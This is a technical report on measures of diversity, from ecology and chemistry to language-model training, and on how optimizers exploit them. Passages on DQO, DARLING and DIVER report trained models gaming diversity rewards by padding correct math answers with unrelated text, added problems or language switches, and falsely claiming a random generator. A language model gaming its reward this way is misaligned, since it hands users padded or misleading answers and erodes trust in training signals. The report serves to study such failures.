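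They study a family of measures based on similarities Z_ij, which usually run from 0 for completely different types to 1 for identical ones. The ordinariness of type i is its average similarity to a random member of the population, (Zp)_i = Σ Z_ij p_j. The diversity of order q is one over a kind of average ordinariness:

D_q = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

A low q gives more weight to rare types. D₂ is one over the average similarity of two random members, so if similarity is 1 minus distance, maximizing D₂ also maximizes Rao's Q. If different types have no similarity, D_q approaches the exponential of Shannon's entropy in nats as q approaches 1. For a population of n equally common and completely different types, D_q equals n for every q, so one can read D_q as an effective number of types.

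Different values of q often rank two populations in opposite orders. But for any symmetric table of similarities, a single distribution maximizes D_q for every q, and the maximum value is the same for every q. Leinster (2009) first proved this in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity*, and the later paper with Meckes gives a shorter proof.

The proof uses the fact that D_q never rises as q increases. It stays constant exactly when all the types that have a share are equally ordinary. Leinster and Meckes show that some distribution p with this property also maximizes D₀. Any other distribution r then satisfies

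D_q(r) ≤ D₀(r) ≤ D₀(p) = D_q(p)

A similar chain of inequalities shows that if a distribution is best for one q above 0, it is best for every q above 0. Leinster (2020) notes in *Entropy and diversity* that almost every finite set of types with distances between them has only one such distribution.

It follows that giving more weight to rare types cannot bring back a type that the maximum has dropped. Someone who dislikes the result has to change the similarities or add a constraint. The four types on a line show how much depends on the rule that turns distance into similarity:

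| Similarity at distance d | Best shares at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − d/3 | 50%, 0, 0, 50% | 2 |
| 1 if d is at most 1, otherwise 0 | 50%, 0, 50%, 0 (among others) | 2 |
| e^(−d) | 31%, 19%, 19%, 31% | 2.39 |
| 1 if d is 0, otherwise 0 | 25% each | 4 |

The positions are the same in every row. Only the value placed on small differences changes.

Leinster and Meckes give the same answer to people who object to losing species. Those people assume that the distinctions between species are very valuable, so they should set the similarities low. The maximum keeps every type if each type's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1, or if the similarities come from an evolutionary tree. If two species are almost identical, losing one matters little.

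The best distribution is correct if the similarities are right, but it can depend on differences in similarity too small for anyone to measure. In *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, Eguchi (2026) describes four species by one trait each, with values 0, 1 + ε, 1 − ε and 0.5. The distances are squared differences in the trait, and a constraint represents limited local capacity. For any small positive ε, the best mixture is 45% species 1 and 55% species 2. For any small negative ε, the 55% goes to species 3 instead. Species 4, whose trait value is in the middle, gets nothing in either case.

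Eguchi then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to the four traits. The highest-scoring collection favoured species 2 in 152 of 300 trials and species 3 in the other 148, while the best score typically changed by less than 0.0001. In general, the best score cannot change by more than the largest error in any distance, so a stable score is not evidence that the collection that achieves it is stable.

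The fix in the same paper is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference mixture. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Without the penalty, raising ε from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the four shares by a total of 1.10. The total change falls to 0.38 with τ = 0.005, 0.10 with τ = 0.02 and 0.04 with τ = 0.05. The penalty lowers Q slightly and requires choosing a reference mixture.

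### The smallest distance attracts outliers

Another way to prevent clusters is to maximize the smallest distance between any two items. A close variant maximizes the sum of each item's distance to its nearest neighbour. Both measures work well within a well-defined range. With the grey squares, for example, maximizing the smallest distance gives an even spread.

Maximizing the smallest distance between chosen items favors worthless items when they lie far from everything else. Suppose that all ordinary items lie within a distance of 1 of one another, and that ten broken items each lie at a distance of 10 from every other item. Any set with two or more ordinary items has a smallest distance of at most 1, while a set of ten with at most one ordinary item has a smallest distance of 10. So the best set of ten contains at least nine broken items.

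A common shortcut builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set so far. If a library of a million photographs contains ten corrupted files like the broken items above, the first eleven picks will include all ten. A larger library doesn't help, because another ordinary photograph is always close to one already in the set.

Even without broken items, a search in many dimensions ends up near the boundary. In a square with sides of length 1, 19% of the area is within 0.05 of an edge. In a 100-dimensional cube of the same width, more than 99.99% of the volume (1 − 0.9^100) is within 0.05 of a face. An even spread over such a space therefore consists almost entirely of items that are extreme in at least one respect. Those items may be interesting or defective, depending on what lies near the boundary.

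### Counting circles

Chemists care about variety because laboratory tests are expensive, computer predictions of which molecules will work are unreliable, and a varied set of candidates is more likely to contain one that works. In *How Much Space Has Been Explored?*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose a measure of variety called #Circles, which is the largest number of molecules one can pick from a set so that every two are more than a distance t apart.

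The distance between two molecules is 1 minus the fraction of their combined structural features that both have. Once two molecules are more than t apart, extra distance does not increase #Circles, so a far outlier counts no more than a molecule just past the threshold. But #Circles still counts the outlier, even if it is worthless.

This count is also a special case of Leinster and Meckes's result. If similarity is 1 for molecules at most t apart and 0 otherwise, the maximum effective number of types equals #Circles. Dividing the population evenly among the picked molecules and dropping the rest reaches this maximum. Finding the exact number is NP-hard in general, so Xie and colleagues use a fast approximation.

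They justify the measure with three axioms:

- Monotonicity: adding molecules to a set never lowers the score.
- Subadditivity: the score of two sets combined is never more than the sum of their scores.
- Dissimilarity: of two pairs that share a molecule, the one with the larger distance scores at least as high.

Average distance is not monotonic, because adding a molecule can lower it. Two molecules at distance 1 have an average of 1, and adding a third at distance 0.5 from both lowers it to 0.67. An optimizer that can choose the size of its set can therefore raise the average by discarding useful molecules. The sum of nearest-neighbour distances is not monotonic either.

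Xie and colleagues write that only #Circles meets all three axioms, but their summary table lists the plain count of distinct molecules as meeting all three too. The table must be right, since that count is #Circles with t = 0. The count passes the dissimilarity axiom because the axiom allows ties, and every pair of distinct molecules scores 2. So the axioms exclude average distance but allow a measure that counts every trivial variant as new, and the threshold t has to be what keeps those variants from being counted.

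Their experiments support this more directly. They used 10,000 molecules from a database, in 50 classes of biological activity, and tested how well each measure tracked the number of classes a subset covered. For subsets of a fixed size, #Circles and the sum of nearest-neighbour distances did best. For sets that grew one molecule at a time, #Circles did best and average distance did poorly. A threshold of 0.75 worked well for #Circles in both tests, though being able to adjust the threshold gave it some advantage.

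They also compared programs that generate molecules. They kept only the molecules that a model predicted would act on a protein related to Alzheimer's disease and that seemed suitable as drugs and easy to make. They ran one program, MARS, both with and without a variety measure in its objective. As a baseline, they filtered 11 million known compounds from databases in the same way.

| Source | Distinct molecules | Average distance | #Circles, t = 0.75 | #Circles, t = 0.80 |
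|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 1,250 | 0.827 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| RationaleRL | 526 | 0.762 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| MARS | 134,000 | 0.736 | 22.6 | 7.3 |
| MARS with average distance | 177,000 | 0.752 | 24.4 | 8.8 |
| MARS with nearest-neighbour sum | 221,000 | 0.752 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| MARS with #Circles | 179,000 | 0.749 | 30.2 | 9.7 |

MARS produced about 250 times as many distinct molecules as RationaleRL, but the average distance between them was lower. MARS covered more circles than RationaleRL at a threshold of 0.75 but fewer at 0.80, so which generator ranks higher depends on how different two molecules must be to count separately. Rewarding average distance raised the number of circles at 0.75 by less than the margins of error. Rewarding #Circles or the nearest-neighbour sum raised it by about a third, and the two results are too close to show which reward worked better. No generator matched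 the 1,250 molecules from the databases.

### Volume and its blind spots

Another family of measures scores the set as a whole by the volume it spans. If each item is a vector of length 1 and the similarity of two items is their dot product, the determinant of the matrix of pairwise similarities is the square of the volume of the slanted box with those vectors as edges. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for perpendicular vectors (s = 0), 0.19 for s = 0.9, and 0 for duplicates (s = 1).

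Adding an item multiplies the volume by the item's distance from the line, plane or higher-dimensional space that the other items span. A near-duplicate lies almost inside that space, so it brings the volume close to zero however far away the remaining items are.

Suppose one set of four items consists of two pairs, with a similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. In a second set of four, every two items have a similarity of 0.5. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the average distance is 0.67 for the clustered set and 0.5 for the other. The determinant of the similarity matrix is 0.0004 for the clustered set and 0.31 for the other, which is nearly 800 times larger.

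The determinant also has weaknesses. Like the smallest distance, it is zero for any set with even one exact duplicate. It is also zero for any set with more items than dimensions. With dot products as similarities, exact opposites count as duplicates because they lie on the same line. Maximizing the determinant still favors outliers, because nonsense that points in an unused direction adds as much volume as a good item would. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a form of this, in which a model padded correct answers with irrelevant text.

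### One hundred city recommendations

Chen and colleagues used the determinant to train language models, in a method they call DQO. For each prompt, the model writes k answers, and a separate model turns each answer into an embedding of length 1. Training then maximizes

Σ reward + α log det(L) − β · KL

where L is the k-by-k table of dot products, α sets the weight on variety and the KL term penalizes moving far from the original model.

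The logarithm of L's determinant falls without limit as two answers become identical, which made training unstable, so L was replaced with L + I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). This keeps the logarithm between 0 and k, but it also weakens the penalty for clusters. For the two sets of four items above, the determinants become 9.1 and 11.8. The second set still scores higher, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of nearly 800.

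Each answer also gets its own credit for variety, which compares the whole group with the group without that answer:

log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

If four answers are identical, each gets log(5/4), or 0.22. If they are all perpendicular, each gets log 2, or 0.69. If three are identical and the fourth is perpendicular to them, the fourth gets 0.69 and the others get 0.29 each, so training pushes the model toward whatever the rest of the group lacks.

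To compare the determinant with average distance, they trained three versions of a model to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. One learned from the quality reward alone. The other two used DQO, one with average pairwise distance as the variety term and one with the determinant. They then sampled 100 recommendations from each version.

The model trained on the reward alone tended to recommend the same city. With average distance, two major cities dominated the recommendations. The determinant gave the most varied set of the three.

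Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, predicts the two dominant cities. The model draws its answers independently, so the expected distance between two answers is Q for the model's distribution over answers, and Q can be highest when two groups of answers share nearly all of the probability. The distances were between embeddings of the written recommendations, not between places on a map.

The test uses a single prompt, chosen to make the contrast easy to see. It shows that two clusters can appear in a trained language model as well as in the algebra, but it doesn't measure how often they would appear in ordinary use.

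## Trivial variants that a measure counts as new

Many measures simpler than embedding distance check only whether two items are identical, so a tiny difference adds as much to the score as a large one. Embedding distances are at least small for near-copies.

When a measure counts each trivial variant as new, an optimizer scores highest by making the easiest edits, just as easy differences crowded out valued ones in the earlier budget example. If one original design takes as much effort as 1,000 slight changes to known items, the optimizer scores 1,000 times as high by making the changes.

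### One extra carbon atom

GuacaMol, a benchmark for programs that generate molecules, uses measures of this kind. *Compressed graph representation for scalable molecular graph generation* describes the procedure, in which a program learns from 1,591,378 known molecules and then generates 10,000. Validity is the share that standard chemistry software can process. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that aren't duplicates, and novelty is the share that don't appear in the training data.

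Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) showed how little these scores require in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. They wrote a deliberately trivial program called AddCarbon, which works in three steps:

1. Pick a molecule from the training data.
2. Insert one carbon atom at a random position in its SMILES string, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text.
3. Return the result if it is a valid molecule that the training data doesn't contain.

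Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES. Adding a C at the end gives CCOC, an ether, and inserting it anywhere else gives CCCO, propanol. Some insertions fail the validity check, such as adding a C to the end of CF (fluoromethane), which gives CFC, where fluorine would need two bonds.

*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper, reproduces its scores. The last two columns of the table show how closely the generated set resembles real molecules, the first in chemical properties and the second in the features of a trained network. Higher scores are better in every column.

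| Program | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | Property match | Network match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies of training molecules | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| LSTM (a neural network that writes SMILES) | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| VAE (another neural network) | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |

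Copying known molecules earns high scores on every measure except novelty, and adding one carbon atom to each copy, as AddCarbon does, is enough to fix the novelty score. The two match scores are higher for molecules close to known ones, while any change counts as new, so the smallest change does well on both match and novelty. Of the six programs in the full comparison that don't simply copy, only the LSTM had a better network match than AddCarbon.

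The uniqueness scores mostly reflect the size of the training set. 10,000 random draws form about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1.59 million chance of being the same molecule. That gives about 31 repeats and a uniqueness of 0.997, which matches the copying program's score.

Adding one carbon isn't always trivial, because a single methyl group can change how strongly a drug binds to its target. Medicinal chemists sometimes add one on purpose, but they have a reason for where they put it, unlike AddCarbon, which inserts a carbon at a random position.

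*Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) compares AddCarbon with other methods on another collection of molecules, and concludes that generating molecules isn't particularly hard and that complex methods generally do no better than simple ones. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) cites scores of 99.94% for AddCarbon's novelty and 99.86% for its uniqueness, and warns that such numbers can mislead.

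### From yes-or-no novelty to degrees of novelty

By 2026, some chemists treated uniqueness and novelty scores as minimum requirements. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, treat them mainly as sanity checks against memorized and duplicated molecules, and cite AddCarbon as the reason. Their results show why ranking methods by novelty would be a mistake. Their system, CoMole, came first at hitting the requested value on all nine chemical properties tested, but its novelty of 0.939 was lower than that of ten of the twelve competing methods.

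Other papers have changed the measure so that near-copies no longer count fully as new. *What to randomize matters* (2026) compares two generators, each trained on only 1,000 molecules. One used randomized SMILES, in which the same molecule has several spellings (ethanol is both CCO and OCC), and 80% of its molecules were novel. The other used randomized SAFE, a notation that builds molecules from fragments, and 94% of its molecules were novel. The paper then discards every novel molecule that shares more than 0.7 of its structural features with its nearest neighbour in the training data. This removes 34% of the SMILES generator's novel molecules and 5.5% of the SAFE generator's, lowering novelty to about 53% and 88%.

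A threshold requires a larger edit before a molecule counts as new, but an optimizer aiming for this score would still change each molecule just enough to bring its similarity down to 0.7. *Zatom-2* (2026) avoids a threshold by defining novelty as 1 minus the average similarity between each generated molecule and its nearest training molecule, so a near-copy adds little to the score.

However, a graded measure can again give high scores to outliers like those in the previous section. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) replaces yes-or-no checks on crystals with distances. The generator CDVAE scored highest for novelty on one of these distances. The paper attributes this to physically implausible crystals, citing calculated energies far above those of stable materials.

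*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) makes minimal edits by design. When its generator drafts a molecule that is already in the database, a search ranks possible changes to the molecule's text by how much probability they lose, and picks the change that loses the least while producing an unseen molecule. This is a reasonable way to avoid copying while keeping the molecule suitable as a drug. But the procedure itself produces the perfect novelty score, so the score doesn't measure how original the designs are.

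### Counting words instead of meanings

Measures of variety in text often compare sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation based on the share of a translation's n-grams that also occur in human translations of the same text. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those shares for several values of n, usually 1 to 4, and penalizes translations that are too short. Self-BLEU computes this score for each text in a set, using the other texts as the reference translations, and averages the results. A high self-BLEU means the texts repeat one another.

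We can pair the sentence "The medicine is safe for young children" with a paraphrase, "Kids can take this drug without danger", or with a sentence that means the opposite, "The medicine is unsafe for young children". All three sentences have seven words. The self-BLEU column uses single words and word pairs.

| Second sentence | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 14/14 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 0 |
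| Opposite meaning | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/12 = 0.67 | √(6/7 · 4/6) = 0.76 |

Every measure in the table scores the paraphrase as completely different and the contradiction as mostly repetition. A parent deciding whether to give a child the medicine would need the opposite ranking.

Longer n-grams don't solve this. With n = 4, the safe and unsafe sentences also get a perfect distinct-4 score of 1, because the changed word is in the middle and every run of four words includes it. Changing every fourth word of a text makes all its 4-grams new, so a program could make a copy of a 100-word text score as maximally varied by replacing 25 words with unusual synonyms.

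In 2021, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested whether such measures track variety of content or only variety of form. They asked people to write sets of responses that either differed in content or said the same thing in different words, and checked how well each measure separated the two kinds of set. Human raters did this much better than the automatic measures. Tevet and Berant also found that sampling a language model's words more randomly, the usual way to make its output more varied, mostly changes the form and not the meaning.

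### DARLING: paying for different meanings

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method mainly from Meta that is meant to reward variety of meaning directly. A language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier decides for every pair whether the two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug", those two each score 2/3, while the other two differ in meaning from all the others and score 1. The reward is the diversity score multiplied by a quality score.

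The classifier learned from human judgments on pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with people 78% of the time. An earlier classifier trained on the same data reached 79% but could read only 512 tokens, and general models such as GPT-4o did worse. Even if we treat human judgments as correct, the classifier still misjudges about one pair in five.

Li and colleagues had no such judgments for mathematics, so they used a large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to label whether two solutions used different strategies, and trained a second classifier on those labels. The classifier's 89% accuracy on 200 test pairs measures how often it agreed with the large model.

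The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. GPT-4o was the judge for both. "Meanings" is the average number of answers to a prompt that differ in meaning, according to a classifier.

| Reward during training | General win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Meanings | Distinct-4 |
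|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

On the small model, training for quality alone cut the number of different meanings by more than half, while distinct-4 barely changed. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it lowered the number of meanings from 2.95 to 2.31 but raised distinct-4 from 91.7% to 94.6%. DARLING restored the lost meanings on the small model. On the large one, it reached 4.26 meanings and raised the general win rate from 73.3% to 80.4%.

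The gain in the number of meanings is partly built in, because the classifier that counts them learned from the same human judgments as the one DARLING trains against. The gain in quality is also smaller than it first appears. Standard training divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which magnifies small and noisy differences. DARLING and the method in the third row of the table both omit this rescaling. Compared with that method, DARLING improved the general win rate by 2.6 points, and its 0.7-point gain on creative writing is well within the margin of error.

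Sample answers suggest that some trivial differences remain after DARLING training. One user asked which shop to check first for a leather wallet, and wanted a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long justification. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, though the user had asked for none. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model chose 53 four times. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of its answers it said the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator.

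Computer programs allow a stricter test of equivalence. Li and colleagues mention work by Shypula and others in which two programs count as the same if they produce the same output on every test input. Under this test, renaming variables doesn't make a program count as new, although printing an extra space might.

### A reward for new word sequences

The fourth row of the table comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of 4-grams. An answer's diversity score became

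number of different 4-grams found only in this answer / total number of 4-grams in this answer

On general requests and creative writing, this simple reward roughly matched DARLING on quality, scoring slightly higher on creative writing and slightly lower on the general win rate. It also raised the number of meanings from 2.28 to 3.59, compared with 5.49 for DARLING, so new wording does bring some new content.

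The results on mathematics were worse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems. The quality score was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the model on four sets of competition problems and measured how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

| Reward during training | One attempt | Best of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
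| None (original model) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model trained on 4-grams often switched to another language or added reflections on how hard the problem was. In one example, it answered a geometry problem correctly and then padded the response with sections under headings such as "What I Learned" and "Score Prediction".

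The formula shows why this raises the score. Correct solutions to the same problem share many equations and phrases. Suppose a solution has 300 different 4-grams and 120 of them appear in no other answer, for a score of 0.4. Adding unrelated commentary with 300 new 4-grams raises the score to 420/600, or 0.7, and the final answer is still correct. Translating the solution into a language that no other answer uses could bring the score close to 1, but neither change adds a new way to solve the problem.

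For creative writing, a trained model scores the quality of the whole text, so stray commentary probably lowers the reward. For mathematics, the checker tests only whether the final answer is correct. This difference may explain why the same diversity reward did well on creative writing and badly on mathematics.

The average loss on single attempts is only 0.9 points, and three of the four tests have 30 problems each. The clearest evidence is from OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems. There, the 4-gram reward lowered single-attempt accuracy from 42.3% to 40.0%, while DARLING raised it to 45.5%. DARLING also raised the average for the best of 128 attempts by 10.2 points on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. Li and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 points on single attempts for that model, but the scores they list for the separate tests average to a gain of 3.9.

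### Varied names in short stories

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) avoids rewards based on word overlap or embeddings because models can exploit them. Its system, DivLM, rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities, such as character names. Another language model identifies these features. It agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another about 92% of the time.

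Genre, style and tone each have a short list of options, so the reward is highest when the stories spread evenly over them. There is no such list for names. Instead, the reward for a story depends on how many of the other stories written for the same prompt share its names:

R = (1 − (1/|Q|) · Σ (g(ν) − 1)/(G − 1))^h

Here Q is the set of names in the story, G is the number of stories, and g(ν) is the number of stories that contain the name ν. The exponent h controls how steeply the reward falls when stories share names. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used G = 10 and h = 5.

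Because the formula averages over names, a model could raise its reward by filling a story with names that appear nowhere else. Suppose a story has two characters and both names occur in all ten stories, so R = 0. Adding eight invented names lowers the average overlap to 0.2 and raises R to 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With 38 invented names, R is 0.77, although the two main characters still have the same names as in every other story.

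To prevent this, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cap the number of names in the denominator at u, the number that the original model typically uses in a story. They replace |Q| with the smaller of |Q| and u, and limit the sum to u as well. If u is 5, the story above gets 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, whether it has three invented names or 38. Beyond the cap, adding an invented name doesn't change the reward, and adding a shared name lowers it. A story without any names gets the average reward of the stories that have some, so leaving names out brings no advantage either.

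The cap doesn't prevent renaming. Ten copies of one story, each with a different set of names, would all get the full reward for names but nothing for genre, style or tone. Since the total is the average of the four parts, their diversity score would be 0.25 out of 1. A model could raise the score by also varying the other three, but none of the four parts measures whether the plot changes.

The reward for names rose from 0.58 with the original Llama-3.1-8B to 0.90 with DivLM, and people noticed more variety overall. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM averaged 3.87 for variety and 4.02 for quality, while DQO, the determinant method from the previous section, averaged 2.82 and 4.01. These ratings cover the whole system, including extra training on fiction, so they don't show how much the names contributed.

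Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a version that replaced the four-part reward with the average distance between the stories' embeddings. Its average distance was almost the same as DivLM's, at 0.230 against 0.226. But its score for stylistic variety was only 0.24, compared with 0.64 for DivLM and 0.29 for the original model.

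## Adding variety to a quality reward: padding, weights and gates

A diversity bonus is a term that rewards varied outputs, and it is either added to a quality reward or multiplied with it. The quality reward rules out the crudest degenerate maxima, since gibberish scores badly on it. But every quality test measures only some features of an output, so an optimizer can satisfy the test and fill the rest of the output with easily produced variation. For example, a reward for new 4-grams led a model to pad its correct solutions.

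Padding also raises the determinant bonus in DQO. Suppose a model gives the same correct solution four times but appends a different unrelated passage to each, which lowers the similarity between every two responses from 1 to 0.5. The bonus, log det(L + I), rises from 1.61 to 2.47, and a checker that checks only the final answer still gives all four full marks.

### A right answer followed by another problem

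Chen and colleagues ran into this when they used DQO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At first, they rewarded only correct final answers, plus the diversity bonus. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find the total. The trained model correctly answered 110, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5 + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵.

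To discourage this, they multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. In the next example, the question is how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to in five days. The model correctly answered 5, then made up and solved another problem about how long Bobby walks his dog after meals. The added problem is close enough to the prompt to pass the similarity check, but it still doesn't help the person who asked.

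The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, a trained network that scores the whole response. But this gives up the main advantage of an answer check, which is that a wrong answer fails however persuasive the response is. They list the need for a reward model as a limitation, and they believe that rewards based only on the final answer are inherently open to exploits like padding when combined with other objectives.

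### Paying for variety in wrong answers

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined an answer check with a diversity bonus and got better results than without the bonus. Their method, DIVER, samples eight answers to each mathematics problem and measures variety in one of two ways. Textual diversity is 1 minus an answer's average BLEU similarity to the others. Equational diversity is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with ten formulas, four of them unique, scores 0.4.

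DIVER gives the bonus only to correct answers, caps it, and lowers its weight during training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version that used both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for similar training without the bonus. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%.

The bonus had to be restricted to correct answers. When it went to all answers, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy was still poor. Hu and colleagues explain that a model can easily produce variety on any problem but rarely finds correct answers to hard ones.

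The arithmetic of the training method makes this worse. DIVER builds on GRPO, which compares each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight answers are wrong and each earns only a bonus of λd, where d is its diversity and λ is the weight. The numerator and the denominator are then both proportional to λ, so λ cancels. A weight of 0.01 therefore has exactly the same effect as a weight of 1, and the bonus is the only training signal on these problems.

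Rewarding only correct answers fixes this, because wrong answers then all get 0. But the same cancellation occurs when all eight answers are correct and each gets 1 + λd. The pressure to differ is therefore at full strength on easy problems, whatever the weight, and answers can differ through padding. The cap limits this better than a lower weight can, because answers that have all reached it get the same reward, which removes the pressure.

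The DIVER paper also offers a theorem that the bonus cannot change which policies are best, whatever its weight, but this is false for some weights. The theorem treats the bonus as a series of small rewards, one for each token, equal to the change in diversity that the token brings. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the diversity of the finished answer. They would be harmless if the total were the same for every answer, but it differs. With λ = 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.8 gets 1.6, while a correct one with a diversity of 0.2 gets only 1.4, including the reward of 1 for being correct. The failed runs are what one would expect without the theorem's guarantee. The rule that wrong answers get no bonus is what protects accuracy in DIVER.

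That rule doesn't prevent padding by itself, since the 4-gram reward also paid only for correct solutions in mathematics.

### How much weight is too much

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the bonus in two ways. One was the weight α. The other was the stabilizing term, the multiple γ of the identity matrix in log det(L + γI), which is normally 1. A smaller γ makes duplicates more expensive. For four answers, the gain from going from identical to completely different embeddings is

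α · log [ (1 + γ)⁴ / (γ³(4 + γ)) ]

With α = 1, this gain is 1.2 for γ = 1, 2.2 for γ = 0.5 and 5.9 for γ = 0.1. The table compares it with the training results. The distinct-4 scores cover ten answers to each prompt. Quality is a reward model's score on instruction-following tasks and the percentage of correct answers on mathematics tasks.

| Task | α | γ | Largest gain | Distinct-4 | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
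|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Instructions | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| Instructions | 1 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| Instructions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.49 | 77.5 | 92.0 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
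| Mathematics | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 78.0 | 93.2 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

Moderate pressure for variety, applied by lowering γ from 1 to 0.5, raised variety on both tasks and slightly improved quality. Lowering γ further, from 0.5 to 0.1, cut the score for instruction-following by almost half. With α = 2, the same change reduced accuracy in mathematics by 14.5 points.

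The size of the gain explains part of this. Training scaled the quality rewards so that each answer could receive at most about 1, or about 4 for the group. A gain of 5.9 exceeds that, so four worthless but completely different answers can outscore four excellent identical ones. But this comparison is only a rough guide. In mathematics, α = 5 with γ = 1 also offers a gain of 5.8, yet accuracy was 77.7%, slightly higher than the 76.8% without any bonus.

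Small differences in the instruction-following scores mean little, because the setting in the first row scores 6.56 in this comparison and 5.92 in another from the same paper. In that other comparison, raising α to 1.5 or 2 lowered the score to 5.47 and 5.42, against 5.65 without a bonus, but these differences from the no-bonus score are well below the 0.64 gap between the two scores for the same setting. The scores also come from the reward model used in training, so any padding that the model fails to detect won't lower them.

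Strong pressure toward variety can hurt someone who reads only one answer but help someone who can check several. In mathematics with α = 1 and γ = 0.1, single answers were less accurate, but the model solved 93.9% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, the highest figure in any of these runs.

### Adding and multiplying

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining quality and variety in an example with three possible answers. Answers A and B are right and earn 1, and C is wrong and earns 0. The table uses this example, with variety measured as the chance that two random answers differ. The "sum" columns add weighted variety to the share of right answers. The "product" column multiplies each answer's reward by the share of other answers that differ from it, then averages the results.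 This report adds the last row, where the variety measure counts every padded copy of A as a new answer.

| What the model answers | Share right | Variety | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
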